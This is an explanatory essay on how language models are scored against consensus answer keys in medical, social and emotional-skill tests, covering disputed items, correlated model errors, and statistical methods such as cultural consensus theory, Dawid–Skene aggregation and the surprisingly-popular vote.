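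The models lost points largely by overusing the ends of the scale. Where the panel thought a symptom made the diagnosis "slightly more likely", a model's answer was often "much more likely". This could reflect how the models use rating scales rather than poor medical judgment. Moving all of a model's answers one step towards the middle and scoring them again would test this. If the score rises sharply, the model's answers were in the right direction but too extreme.

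Some of the errors look more serious than that. The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds* reports that the models treated irrelevant details as important about 90% of the time. If a detail has no bearing on the diagnosis, any change it causes in the answer is a mistake. The panel decided which details were irrelevant, but relevance is an empirical question, and hospital records could often confirm whether the panel was right.

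Reasoning models, which are built to reason at length before answering, had no clear advantage. *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, an earlier version of the study, tested four models. The reasoning model o1-preview scored 58.5%, lower than GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, at 63.6%. In the later version, another reasoning model, o3, scored highest.

*ER-Reason* (2025) uses questions in the same style but takes them from real emergency room notes, and each question in a case adds the next piece of evidence. Real patients often get a confirmed diagnosis, so a test like this could eventually check the doctors' judgments as well as the models'.

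A percentage of agreement with a panel is very hard to interpret without a human comparison. *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios of early breast cancer* compares models with the votes of the St. Gallen 2025 expert panel. Overall, the models picked the panel's first choice between 54% and 64% of the time, and one of its top two between 77% and 89%. Those rates could be poor or respectable, depending on how often individual panelists picked the same treatments. If the winning treatment typically got 60% of the votes, then a typical panelist also picked it 60% of the time.

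### What happened on the disputed items

Mittelstädt and colleagues report enough detail to show whether the chatbots lost points through occasional errors or by consistently disagreeing with the key. Test-takers choose the best and the worst response to each of 12 situations, making 24 choices in all. Each chatbot took the test ten times. On six of the choices, the chatbots matched the key in fewer than half of their runs.

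| Choice | Applicants | Copilot | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | you.com |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation 1, worst | 69% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Situation 4, worst | 59% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 70% |
| Situation 7, worst | 31% | 0% | 0% | 90% | 0% | 30% |
| Situation 9, best | 59% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Situation 11, best | 29% | 10% | 0% | 100% | 70% | 60% |
| Situation 12, best | 57% | 20% | 0% | 100% | 80% | 10% |

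In Situation 9, all five chatbots missed the best response in all ten runs, though 59% of the applicants chose it. They all identified the keyed worst response every time, so they hadn't misread the whole situation. The chatbots disagreed with one another on the other five choices, which makes it less likely that the key was the problem.

Claude's errors were particularly concentrated. It lost 4.6 of the 24 points, and four of those came from four choices that it missed in every run: both choices in situation 1, the worst response in situation 4 and the best response in situation 9. If the 109 consultants were wrong about all four, Claude deserved a score closer to 23.4 than to the 19.4 it received.

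In some of these cases, the experts may have rated two actions almost equally. When the chatbots missed, they usually picked the action that the experts had ranked next, and they reversed best and worst only about 1% of the time. If two actions in situation 9 had averages of 4.1 and 4.0, best/worst scoring would give full credit for one and nothing for the other. The test's author has the experts' averages, which would show whether the ratings were this close.

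Models can also match the experts' answers when most people do not. In situation 2, the chatbots agreed with the key on the best response in 90% of their runs, while only 26% of the applicants did.

Strimling and colleagues looked for scenarios where GPT-4.5's ratings were furthest from the human average, then checked whether the newer models made the same errors. The table shows five of the ten largest errors. A minus sign means that the model rated the behaviour less appropriate than people did.

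| Scenario | People's average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mumble at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |
| Kiss at the movies | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 |
| Run at a football game | 4.55 | +3.22 | +1.14 | +3.30 | +1.97 |
| Read in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | +1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
| Wave to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | −4.70 | +1.13 | +0.13 | +0.70 |

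The error on waving in one's own room was specific to GPT-4.5, but all four models rated mumbling at the movies as less appropriate than people did, and kissing there as more appropriate. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people think of mumbling as the considerate way to talk in a cinema, while the models' ratings reflect the word's bad associations. They also suggest that books and films contain more kissing in cinemas than real audiences would tolerate. Both explanations are plausible but untested.

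Since these questions are about custom, the average rating is close to being the right answer, and the models were wrong about it unless they and the people understood the phrase differently. "Read in church" could mean following a hymn or finishing a novel, and an average of 6.43 may combine high ratings for the hymn with low ones for the novel. An item like that needs rewording before anyone decides who was wrong.

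Across all 555 scenarios, the errors of any two models correlated at between 0.29 and 0.60. Part of this correlation is an artefact of which people rated each scenario. If a scenario's 40 raters happened to be unusually strict, every model will look too lenient on it. Based on the standard errors, this could account for a correlation of about 0.1, so most of the correlation comes from errors the models share.

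*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) suggests where to look for disputed items. In the situational judgment tests it describes, ten people each chose what to do, while the models had to commit to one course of action. The models differed most from people where people were most divided. The answer keys for those items are also the least reliable. If 55% of the public favours one action, a panel of ten will favour the other about a quarter of the time.

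### Why agreement among models doesn't overturn a key

Five chatbots rejected the key's answer for situation 9 50 times out of 50. This would be strong evidence that the key is wrong if the chatbots made their mistakes independently. Together they missed the key on about 30% of all choices, and five independent test-takers with that error rate would all miss the same choice only about once in 400.

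But chatbots are not independent, because they learn from much of the same text and their developers train them in similar ways. Copilot and ChatGPT both ran on versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, and Mittelstädt and colleagues think the you.com assistant probably did too.

The models' effectiveness ratings were more alike than their agreement with the experts can explain. Claude's ratings correlated at 0.87 with the experts' averages and Gemini's at 0.78. If the experts were right and the two models' errors were unrelated, Claude and Gemini should have correlated with each other at the product of those figures, about 0.68, but they correlated at 0.92. For Copilot and ChatGPT, the expected figure was 0.63 and the actual one 0.98. The models clearly share something that the experts don't, but we can't tell from the correlations whether it is a mistake or an insight.

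Six models that tend to miss the same items are worth fewer than six witnesses. If the average correlation between their errors is ρ, then *k* models carry about as much information as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Schlegel and colleagues report an intraclass correlation of 0.88 between their six models across 105 items, without making clear whether it describes a single model or the average of all six. If it is for a single model, the six count as about 1.1 independent test-takers. If it is for the average, ρ is 0.55 and they count as 1.6.

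The clearest warning comes from a study of a different subject, *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026), which tested whether language models can judge if later research had answered a scientific question. Seven raters labelled the same 90 astronomy questions as answered, partially addressed, posed but still open, or not addressed. The two human raters were a professional annotation team and a non-expert (Mao). The other five were models, including the recent Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

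Mao measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

| Raters compared | Kappa |
|---|---|
| The two humans | 0.17 |
| Each of the five models and the professional team | 0.17 to 0.26 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.60 |

The two newest models gave identical labels to 67 of the 90 questions, although they come from different companies. Each agreed with the professional team at only 0.21. Someone who tested the models only against each other would have concluded that they were fairly reliable, which is the opposite of what the comparison with the professionals suggests.

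Some agreement between models comes from shared habits. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo had the highest kappa, 0.71, but both rarely used the label "answered", and two raters who avoid the same label will agree a lot regardless of what they understand. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used all four labels, so avoiding a label doesn't explain their agreement.

The study shows that models can agree on a reading that people don't share, so an evaluator who finds several models giving the same answer against the key should consider this as one possible reason. It doesn't show that the models were wrong. One of the two human raters was a non-expert who agreed little with anyone else, and Mao concludes that the labels were defined too vaguely for anyone to apply reliably. If careful readers can't agree on what "answered" means, there may be no correct label for the models to miss.

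Agreement between repeated runs of one model is even weaker evidence. *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels* reports that 24 pathology experts agreed on 141 of 180 questions. Llama 3, with its randomness set to zero, gave consistent answers across five prompts on all 180, including the 39 on which the experts were divided. That consistency is not a good reason to credit it with resolving those 39 questions, because the same model answered each time.

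### A procedure for disputed items

Agreement among models is still useful for choosing which items to examine. The procedure below works for any test with a list of options, and most of the work is in the fourth step.

A reviewer can start by running the model at least ten times on each item and listing the items where its most common answer differs from the key. The reviewer should also include a random sample of items where the model agrees with the key. Reviewing only the disputed items can only raise the model's score, because it misses items where the model and the key are both wrong.

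**2. Do models err together?** Readers can check by giving the same items to models from several developers, counting models built on the same system once. If the models all prefer the same unkeyed answer, as in situation 9, a slip is unlikely and the item is worth examining closely. If their answers scatter across the options, the item may be vague or just hard. The raters' original votes belong in the same table, because a vote of 52 to 48 is weak support for a key.

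**3. Reasons for both answers.** Both the model and the people who chose the keyed answer should explain their choices. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a good way to do this with people. Later in the session, its 49 participants were shown every question they had got wrong again, and then wrote a short justification. Somebody who changes their answer probably slipped the first time, while somebody who repeats it has a reason or at least a consistent misreading.

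**4. Fresh raters who don't know whose answer is whose should judge the item.** They should first answer it without help, then see both answers with the reasons for each, in random order, and answer again. An editor should make the reasons similar in length and style, because long, polished paragraphs reveal which answer is the model's. Nothing should indicate which answer is in the key.

*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports a study that lacked this precaution. One expert rated 180 outputs on forms that displayed an AI judge's scores next to the blank fields. The expert's overall ratings correlated at 0.71 with the judge's, but according to the paper, seeing the scores probably inflated the agreement. With only one expert, the study also could not measure how well two people would have agreed.

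The new raters, like the original ones, should suit the item. Members of the community should rate items about manners, and people who know the kind of team described should rate items about teamwork. Raters are unnecessary if the answer is on record.

New raters should compare the model's answer with the keyed one, not just judge whether the model's is reasonable. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) describes a study by Dalal and colleagues in which people rated the plausibility of some of the "wrong" answers a model had given on the STEU. Some turned out to be reasonable readings of the situation. But an item can have three reasonable answers and still have one that is clearly best, so raters should judge the keyed answer by the same standard.

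A fluent argument can also persuade people to abandon a correct answer. The evaluator can measure this by including a few items with known answers and writing a persuasive argument for a wrong option on each. If a fifth of the raters switch to the wrong option, a similar shift towards the model's answer on a disputed item is weak evidence that the model is right. Mao used a related check, giving an AI judge evidence meant for a different question, so that "not addressed" was the only sensible label. The judge still rated the evidence as relevant 20% of the time.

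**5. Decision and rescoring.** For each item, the key is upheld, the key is replaced, two answers are accepted, or the item is dropped. The rules for deciding, such as requiring a two-thirds majority after voters have read the reasons, should be set before anyone sees the results. Both the people and the model are then rescored with the new key.

The last outcome may be fairly common. Before using the STEU and the STEM, *The Personalization Trap* (2025) had nine annotators look for items whose answer might reasonably depend on who the person in the story was. It dropped every item that at least two of them flagged, which removed nine items from each test, or about a fifth.

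An invented example shows why the sample of undisputed items matters. A model agrees with the key on 32 of 40 items, and people average 25. New raters examine the eight disputed items. They uphold the key on four, prefer the model's answer on three and discard one. They also examine 16 of the 32 undisputed items and find the key wrong on two, which suggests about four such errors in all 32. Suppose half of the people chose the key's original answer on each of these items and a quarter chose the corrected one.

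| Scoring | Model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Original key | 32 of 40 (80%) | 25 of 40 (63%) |
| After reviewing the disputed items only | 35 of 39 (90%) | 23.75 of 39 (61%) |
| After also allowing for errors in the undisputed items | 31 of 39 (79%) | 22.75 of 39 (58%) |

The review seems to raise the model's score by ten percentage points, but checking the items marked correct cancels that gain. An estimate based on two errors in 16 items is very rough, so reviewing every item is better if the test is short enough.

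Fresh raters may share the old raters' mistake. The reasons are meant to prevent this, and they work when somebody can point to a detail that the others overlooked, such as a word in the story or a smile that vanishes too fast. But some people who read faces well can't say how they do it, and a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. If nobody can explain the difference, a second vote will probably match the first, and only a record of what the person felt can settle the item.

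## Estimating accuracy from raters who make mistakes

Records of what someone really felt are rare, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from the raters' votes. Several methods estimate how often each rater is right, or whether a model is more accurate than people, without knowing the correct answers. These methods can work very well when raters make different mistakes, but mostly fail when raters make the same ones.

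### Why voting works

Imagine nine raters answering a two-option question, each with a 70% chance of being right. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right whenever at least five of them are, and the probability of that is

Σ C(9, *j*) × 0.7^*j* × 0.3^(9 − *j*), for *j* from 5 to 9

or about 90%. Twenty-five such raters would reach 98%. The Marquis de Condorcet proved the general result in 1785: if voters are independent and each is better than chance, the majority approaches certainty as the group grows. Below chance the same arithmetic works in reverse, which is why a larger panel did worse on the convincing fake smile.

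Independence means that, given the true answer, one rater's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. You can't tell whether this holds from each rater's 70% accuracy. For example, 70 of 100 questions might be so easy that all nine raters get them right, while all nine get the other 30 wrong. Each rater is still right 70% of the time, but so is the majority, so nine raters are no more accurate than one.

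Real panels fall somewhere in between. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judge whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or left it open. The answer key was the majority answer of 100 people. The models were right 68% of the time on average. A majority of independent judges that accurate should have been right about 94% of the time, even allowing for some items being harder than others. The actual majority was right 72% of the time, about the same as the best single model. The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, which makes the nine worth about 2.2 independent votes.

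Kohli counts any disagreement with the human majority as an error, and all nine models disagreed with the majority on 51 items. The majority may be wrong on some of these. But the nine models' votes also gave only about as much information as two independent votes when the task was to choose the better of two chatbot replies, where the right answers were fixed. Mistakes by the human majority therefore can't be the main reason the models' errors overlap.

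People's errors aren't independent either. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. The true number is probably lower, because a mistake that most annotators make becomes part of the answer key and isn't counted as a mistake.

### Finding out who knows the answers

Anthropologists often don't know the right answers to their questions or who knows them best, for example when they ask villagers which diseases are contagious. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) presents a method for estimating both at once, called cultural consensus theory. Like the leadership tests, it relies on the tendency of people who know a subject to agree about it.

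The theory makes three assumptions:

- Each question has one right answer, which is the same for everybody in the group.
- People answer independently, so they agree only because they know the answer or guess alike.
- The questions are equally hard, so each person has the same chance *D* of knowing the answer to any of them. Romney and colleagues call *D* the person's competence. (In their simulations, fairly large differences in difficulty did little harm.)

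Somebody who doesn't know the answer guesses at random among the *L* options. From this it is possible to work out how often two people should agree:

1. Both know the answer with probability *D*₁*D*₂, and then they certainly agree.
2. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing. A random guess matches whatever the other person said with probability 1/*L*.
3. The share of questions on which they agree is therefore *M* = *D*₁*D*₂ + (1 − *D*₁*D*₂)/*L*.
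4. Rearranging gives *D*₁*D*₂ = (*LM* − 1)/(*L* − 1).

The right-hand side of the last formula is the two people's agreement corrected for guessing, and it contains only quantities the researcher can observe. It equals the product of their competences. One pair isn't enough to determine both competences, but three people form three pairs, which give three equations for the three unknown competences.

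Say Ana, Ben and Carla answer a long list of true-false questions. Ana and Ben agree on 86% of them, Ana and Carla on 81.5%, and Ben and Carla on 78%. With two options the correction is 2*M* − 1, so the corrected figures are 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. Multiplying Ana's two figures and dividing by the third cancels Ben and Carla out:

*D*(Ana)² = 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81

Ana's competence is therefore 0.9, which makes Ben's 0.72 / 0.9 = 0.8 and Carla's 0.63 / 0.9 = 0.7. Larger groups give more equations than unknowns, and a computer finds the competences that best fit the equations.

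The next step is to weight the votes. On a true-false question, a person with competence *D* is right with probability (1 + *D*)/2 and wrong with probability (1 − *D*)/2. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, the best weight for their vote is the logarithm of the ratio:

*w* = ln[(1 + *D*) / (1 − *D*)]

This gives Ana a weight of 2.94, Ben 2.20 and Carla 1.73. If Ana says "true" and the others say "false", "false" wins by 3.93 to 2.94, and the odds in its favour are about 2.7 to 1. If Ben and Carla had competences of 0.5 and 0.4, their weights would be only 1.10 and 0.85, and Ana would outvote them. Weighting improves on a simple vote by letting one well-informed person overrule two badly informed ones.

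Romney and colleagues tried the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-false questions of general knowledge. The competences they estimated without the answer key correlated at 0.93 with those they calculated from it. The weighted vote got 39 of the 40 answers right, and 37 when it used only four of the students, two good and two poor.

The one question that the weighted vote got wrong was whether an actor called Burton played Spartacus. Most students thought he did, but Kirk Douglas played the role. Romney and colleagues write, "We can never guard against such errors completely".

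The method does give a warning when a group has no common answers. When 24 people in Guatemala sorted 27 diseases into contagious and non-contagious, a single underlying factor accounted for 69% of the pattern of agreement and the next largest for 8%, as the theory predicts if everybody draws on the same knowledge to different degrees. When 23 people sorted the diseases by whether they needed hot or cold remedies, the two largest factors accounted for 23% and 20%, and about half the people had negative values on the larger one. Romney and colleagues concluded that these people didn't share a set of beliefs about hot and cold remedies. The check would not have caught the Spartacus mistake, because a shared mistaken belief produces the same pattern of agreement as shared knowledge.

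*Competence, Agreement, and Luck* (2013) points out that the method reports differences in competence between people even when they all know the same amount, so a small difference may be due to luck. The paper provides a test for whether the differences are larger than luck would produce.

### Separate error rates for each answer

Competence is a single number, but people often make one kind of mistake more than another. A trusting rater might recognise 95% of genuine smiles but also mistake 60% of posed smiles for genuine ones. An answer of "genuine" from this rater multiplies the odds that the smile is genuine by only about 1.6 (0.95 / 0.60), while an answer of "posed" multiplies the odds that it is posed by 8 (0.40 / 0.05).

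In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates a separate error rate for each answer. It usually starts from a simple vote:

1. Take the majority answer to each item as a provisional key.
2. For each rater, count how often they gave each answer when the provisional key was "genuine", and how often when it was "posed".
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability of each answer to each item.
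4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

In step 3, the probability that the right answer is *k* is proportional to how common *k* is overall, multiplied by each rater's chance of giving the answer they gave if *k* were right. Multiplying these chances is valid only if the raters' mistakes are independent.

Researchers now use the method on labels from language models. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combines two models' labels this way, starting from 400 human labels instead of a vote. This is sensible, because when two raters disagree, a vote can't settle which of them is wrong. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends Dawid and Skene's method, or a simpler related method that estimates how hard each item is, when models agree little with one another. That is fair advice, but models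 that agree a lot need checking too. Kohli's nine models had strongly related errors, and with them Dawid and Skene's method got 70.7% of the sentence pairs right, slightly less than the simple vote's 72.0%.

### Certifying that a model beats people

A claim that a model outperforms people requires comparing both with the true answers. Xu, Walder and Xu (2023), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, look for an upper bound on the raters' average accuracy and a lower bound on the model's accuracy. If the model's lower bound is higher than the raters' upper bound, the model must be more accurate than the average rater, even though nobody knows the true answers.

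The upper limit for people comes from how often they agree:

1. Two raters who are both right agree, so they agree at least as often as they are both right.
2. Assume that when one rater is right, another is at least as likely to be right as usual. Then both are right at least as often as the product of their accuracies.
3. Taking the average over all pairs, the raters' average accuracy is at most the square root of their average agreement.

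If raters agree 81% of the time, for example, they can't be right more than 90% of the time on average. The strict proof counts each rater's perfect agreement with themselves, which makes the limit loose for small panels. Xu and colleagues also calculate a tighter limit that leaves out this self-agreement, but it is only approximate when some raters are better than others.

The lower limit on the model's accuracy is its score against the answer key, which combines the raters' answers. The key contains mistakes, so the model gets undeserved credit when it repeats one and loses deserved credit when it is right and the key is wrong. Xu and colleagues assume that when the key is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as any particular wrong one, a condition that even random guessing satisfies. Under this assumption, the undeserved credit can't exceed the credit lost,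 so the score can't exceed the true accuracy.

They checked the reasoning on two sets of 100 computer-generated pictures, each containing 20 to 40 coloured shapes. Ten people judged the most common colour in each picture of one set, and ten judged the most common shape in each picture of the other. People were right 84% of the time about colours and 54% about shapes. Both assumptions held; for instance, when the human vote on shapes was wrong, the stronger of two image-recognition models was right 89% of the time. That model's lower limit was above both versions of the human limit with more than four annotators for colours and more than six for shapes.

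Xu and colleagues then applied the method to published results on film-review sentiment and on sentence pairs like Kohli's.

| Task | Strict limit for people | Approximate limit for people | Best model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, five levels | 0.790 | 0.660 | 0.591 |
| Sentiment, positive or negative | 0.960 | 0.939 | 0.971 |
| Sentence pairs | 0.904 | 0.879 | 0.919 |

Using the approximate limit, they report up to 62% confidence that the best model really beats the average annotator on positive or negative sentiment, and over 99.9% on sentence pairs. With the strict limit, the same formula gives at most about 70% for sentence pairs. All these figures account only for chance in which items were in the test, and they depend on both assumptions being true.

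The assumption about the model is the doubtful one. The image-recognition models learned from generated pictures whose contents the generator had recorded, so they could not pick up people's mistakes. The language models learned from text people wrote and labels people gave to similar sentences, so when the human vote on a sentence pair is wrong, they may well be wrong in the same way. Xu and colleagues recommend obtaining some true answers where possible to check the assumptions, and for language models this should be required.

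### Asking raters what other people will say

The methods so far start from the majority answer and adjust it. In 2017, Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a method that can select an answer only a minority gave. Each rater answers the question and also predicts how other people will answer it. The method selects the answer that is more popular than the raters predicted, which Prelec and his colleagues call the "surprisingly popular" answer.

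The fake smile from earlier shows how this works. Of the raters, 64% think it is genuine and 36% see that it is posed. Those who are fooled see nothing odd about the smile and predict that 90% of people will call it genuine. Those who see through it realise that it will fool most people, but predict that only 75% will call it genuine (both predictions are invented).

| Answer | Average prediction | Actual votes | Difference |
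|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 0.64 × 90% + 0.36 × 75% = 84.6% | 64% | −20.6 points |
| Posed | 15.4% | 36% | +20.6 points |

"Posed" loses the vote, but more raters choose it than the group predicted, so the method correctly selects it. This works because the perceptive raters expect many others to miss the right answer, while those who miss it don't realize that some raters will see it.

If the perceptive raters don't have that knowledge, the method can fail. Suppose they assume everybody sees what they see and predict that only 10% will say "genuine". The average prediction for "genuine" then drops to 61.2%, below the actual 64%, and the method picks the wrong answer. The method also fails when a smile fools everyone, because an answer that nobody gives can't be surprisingly popular.

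It can also reward a minority with a bad theory. Say a truthful woman glances up and to the left, and 10% of raters believe that this is a sign of lying. They know that most people haven't heard this theory, so they predict that 85% of raters will call her truthful. Everybody else predicts 95%. The average prediction is 94%, but only 90% call her truthful, so "lying" is surprisingly popular, just as it could be if the minority were right.

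*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tries to adapt the surprisingly popular method to groups of language models. It infers the models' predictions from how often pairs of models give the same answers across many questions, rather than asking for the predictions directly. In a simulation with four models that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time on two-option questions, this version was right 80% of the time and a simple vote 85%. Ai and colleagues also prove that, for models with independent errors, the right answer's expected lead is never larger under this version than under a simple vote.

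They attribute this to language models having less of the bias that the method corrects in people. Another likely reason is that the calculated predictions are averages over many questions, so they can't identify a trick question. In the smile example, a perceptive rater knows that this particular smile will fool people. Having one good model predict the human vote wouldn't help either, because if it predicted the vote perfectly, no answer would be surprisingly popular. The predictions have to come from the raters, including the ones who are fooled.

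### The same shared mistakes under each method

The earlier test of 100 two-option items, where the popular answer is wrong on ten, shows how the methods handle shared error. If each rater on a large panel gives the popular answer 90% of the time on every item, a typical rater is actually correct on 82 items. Two raters also agree 82% of the time, so the limit for people in Xu and colleagues' method is √0.82, or 90.6%. In the last row of the table, all eight slips are on items where the popular answer is right.

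| Test-taker | Really right | Agrees with the key | Estimated competence | Certified as better than people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical rater | 82 | 90 | 0.80 | Not applicable |
| Perfect observer | 100 | 90 | 0.80 | No |
| Always gives the popular answer | 90 | 100 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Gives the popular answer, with eight slips | 82 | 92 | 0.84 | Yes |

Cultural consensus theory gives the perfect observer the same competence as a typical rater, because both agree with the others equally often. It gives a competence of 1 to whoever always picks the popular answer. The weight for a competence of 1 is infinite, so a model that always picked the popular answer would decide every item if it joined the panel. Dawid and Skene's method, starting from the majority answers, would score the test-takers similarly.

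The certificates also go to the wrong test-takers. The test-taker who always gives the popular answer does beat the typical rater, by 90 to 82. But the one with eight slips gets a certificate despite being no better than a typical rater, while the perfect observer falls less than a point short of getting one.

Asking for predictions doesn't correct the scoring of the ten items in this example, because the 10% who get each one right do so by accident. They don't know that the others are wrong, and presumably expect most people to agree with them. If they predict 20% for the popular answer and everybody else predicts 90%, the average prediction is 83%. The actual share is 90%, so the wrong answer is surprisingly popular as well as popular.

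### Models that learned from the raters

A language model's training text comes from much the same population as the raters, so the model could easily resemble the test-takers in the bottom half of that table. *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) applied cultural consensus theory to ten language models and to people in ten countries who had answered the World Values Survey. Models had higher estimated competence than people in some of the 12 subject areas, such as perceptions of corruption, while people scored higher in several others, including happiness and migration. Pothugunta and Lalor warn that the models' higher estimates mean closer agreement with the majority, not better knowledge of the culture.

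(Many of the survey's questions fit the theory badly in any case. Romney and colleagues meant it for shared beliefs and not for individual preferences, and how happy somebody is has no answer that holds for the whole country.)

Pothugunta and Lalor also compared the models' consensus with people's. In the five more ethnically diverse countries, the models agreed among themselves more strongly than people did, both on religious values and on science and technology. Their consensus matched people's on every question about religious values, but on only 36% of the questions about science and technology. As with the astronomy questions, agreement among the models was a poor guide to whether people agreed with them.

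Better statistics can help if only some of the models share a mistake. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) estimates how strongly each pair of judges tends to vote together, so that two judges that always agree get less weight than two that don't. The paper shows that assuming independence can produce near-certainty in the wrong answer even when every judge's error rates are correct, and that adding judges doesn't necessarily fix this. Its method outperformed the classical ones on three real tasks. Errors that nearly all the judges share are much harder to correct. Ai and colleagues selected 13,886 exam questions on which at least two of four strong models had chosen the same wrong option. The simple vote got 17% of them right, and their best weighting got 25%.

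Agreement between models is stronger evidence that an answer is right when there are many possible wrong answers. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), one model wrote 12 candidate solutions to each reasoning problem, and the solution was chosen based on agreement among different models. On one benchmark, the chosen solution was right 57% of the time, compared with 30% when a single model chose. Two models that make independent mistakes on a maths problem will rarely reach the same wrong number, but on a two-option item any two mistakes match. Emotional and social tests usually have two to five options per item, so matching mistakes are common.

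Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*, 2026) found that ten model judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored shared errors. They recommend using trusted examples to choose a voting method before applying it to new data, because the best method depends on whether most of the judges share an error or only a few do.

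Trusted examples can also repair a score. For two-option items, the evaluator needs to know how often the key is wrong and how often the model is right on those items. The model's true accuracy is then

score − (share of items where it repeats the key's mistake) + (share where it is right and the key is wrong)

For example, a model scores 92% on a test whose key is wrong for 10% of the items. If the model is right on 30% of those items, its true accuracy is 92 − 7 + 3 = 88%. If it is right on none of them, its true accuracy is 82%.

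To estimate how often the key is wrong, the evaluator needs a random sample of items with recorded answers. Such a sample contains few of the key's mistakes, perhaps 20 in 200 items, so it gives only a rough estimate of how the model does on them. For a more precise estimate, the evaluator can seek out items with recorded answers that most people get wrong, such as convincing posed smiles, as long as they resemble the items that the key gets wrong.

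## Replacing the vote in tests of emotional and social skill

Trusted answers must come from a source other than the vote they are meant to check. For emotional and social skill, the four main sources are a panel of specialists who consult research and debate the answers, a psychological theory, the person whose feelings the item is about, and a record of what happened. These sources differ a lot in cost and in the kind of insight a test built on them can reward.

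### A panel that consults research and argues

The 21 researchers behind the MSCEIT's expert key each read the test alone and picked their answers. For the MSCEIT 2, Mayer and colleagues wanted something closer to the way established intelligence tests get their answers. They call their method veridical scoring, and it worked like this:

1. The developers reviewed the research on each branch of emotional intelligence, wrote new items based on it, and compiled a scoring manual of 12 to 22 pages per branch.
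2. Eight psychologists who had published in the field, from North America, Europe, Asia and Australia, consulted the manuals and marked each response to 159 items as worth full, partial or no credit.
3. They discussed the items on which they disagreed, and four of them met in person.
4. After a pilot with 523 people, the developers flagged eight items that looked unclear or wrongly scored, and the panel removed six of them.

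The result is still a consensus key, because the right answers are the ones the panel eventually agreed on. Mayer and colleagues report no comparison of those answers with what anyone felt or with how the recommended actions turned out.

A vote taken after discussion is better than an ordinary poll, though. If only one of eight specialists remembers the relevant study, the others will outvote that person in a poll, but in a discussion that person can persuade them. This is much closer to the reasoned agreement Habermas had in mind than collecting separate questionnaires is. The panel could look up the research on bullies and decide that the popular explanation of why Billy beat up Bobby is wrong, or at least too uncertain to use.

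So the method can credit a test-taker who knows better than the public, as long as the research supports their answer, but one who sees more than the panel still loses points. Removing the items that specialists can't settle also removes some of the items on which such a person would stand out. Discussion can also produce agreement without producing knowledge. The panel kept 153 of its 159 items, which could mean that the questions had clear answers or that the eight colleagues persuaded one another. Giving the same manuals to a second panel that worked separately would help to distinguish these explanations. It would also roughly double the work, which already takes a literature review and a good deal of specialists' time.

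The developers also partly fixed the original test's poor precision at high ability levels by removing easy items and keeping those that measured higher ability. On the MSCEIT 2, the average score is 100 and the standard deviation is 15.

| Score | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | 4.5 points | 76 to 94 |
| 130 | 7.5 points | 115 to 145 |

A score of 130 is therefore good evidence that somebody is above average, but it doesn't show precisely how far above. The test gives only about a third as much information (the inverse square of the standard error) at 130 as at 85. Two scores around 130 would need to differ by about 21 points for the difference to be clear. Mayer and colleagues suspect that tests about people may generally be less precise at high scores.

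How well a model appears to do also depends on the comparison group. When 221 people recruited online took both versions of the MSCEIT, they averaged 104 on the old one and 114 on the new one. Nearly all of them had been to college. A model that scored 115 on the MSCEIT 2 would be well above the average North American but about level with these volunteers.

The 83 scored items are worth up to 166 points, and the best of the 3,000 people in the reference sample scored 143, so a model could outscore all of them. This would only show that it agreed with the panel more consistently than anyone in the sample did.

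### Deriving the answer from a theory

With a theory key, the developer can start from the answer and write an item to fit it. The answer to the STEU's item about Alfonso and his unpleasant supervisor was set as "relief" before anyone took the test.

GEMOK-Blends, one of the tests that Schlegel and colleagues gave to language models, uses longer stories with five kinds of cue: how the character judges the situation, what they feel, what they are inclined to do, how they express it and how their body reacts. In one story, Rachel is at a concert by her favourite band. She laughs with her friends and feels like dancing, and when her favourite song starts, her heart beats faster and she closes her eyes. The test-taker chooses the pair of emotions that fits best. The answer key is based on the patterns of cues that are linked to each emotion in theory and earlier research.

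This is the cheapest of the four methods, because it needs no raters and a developer can write as many items as the theory allows. It can also credit an answer that few people give, if the theory is right.

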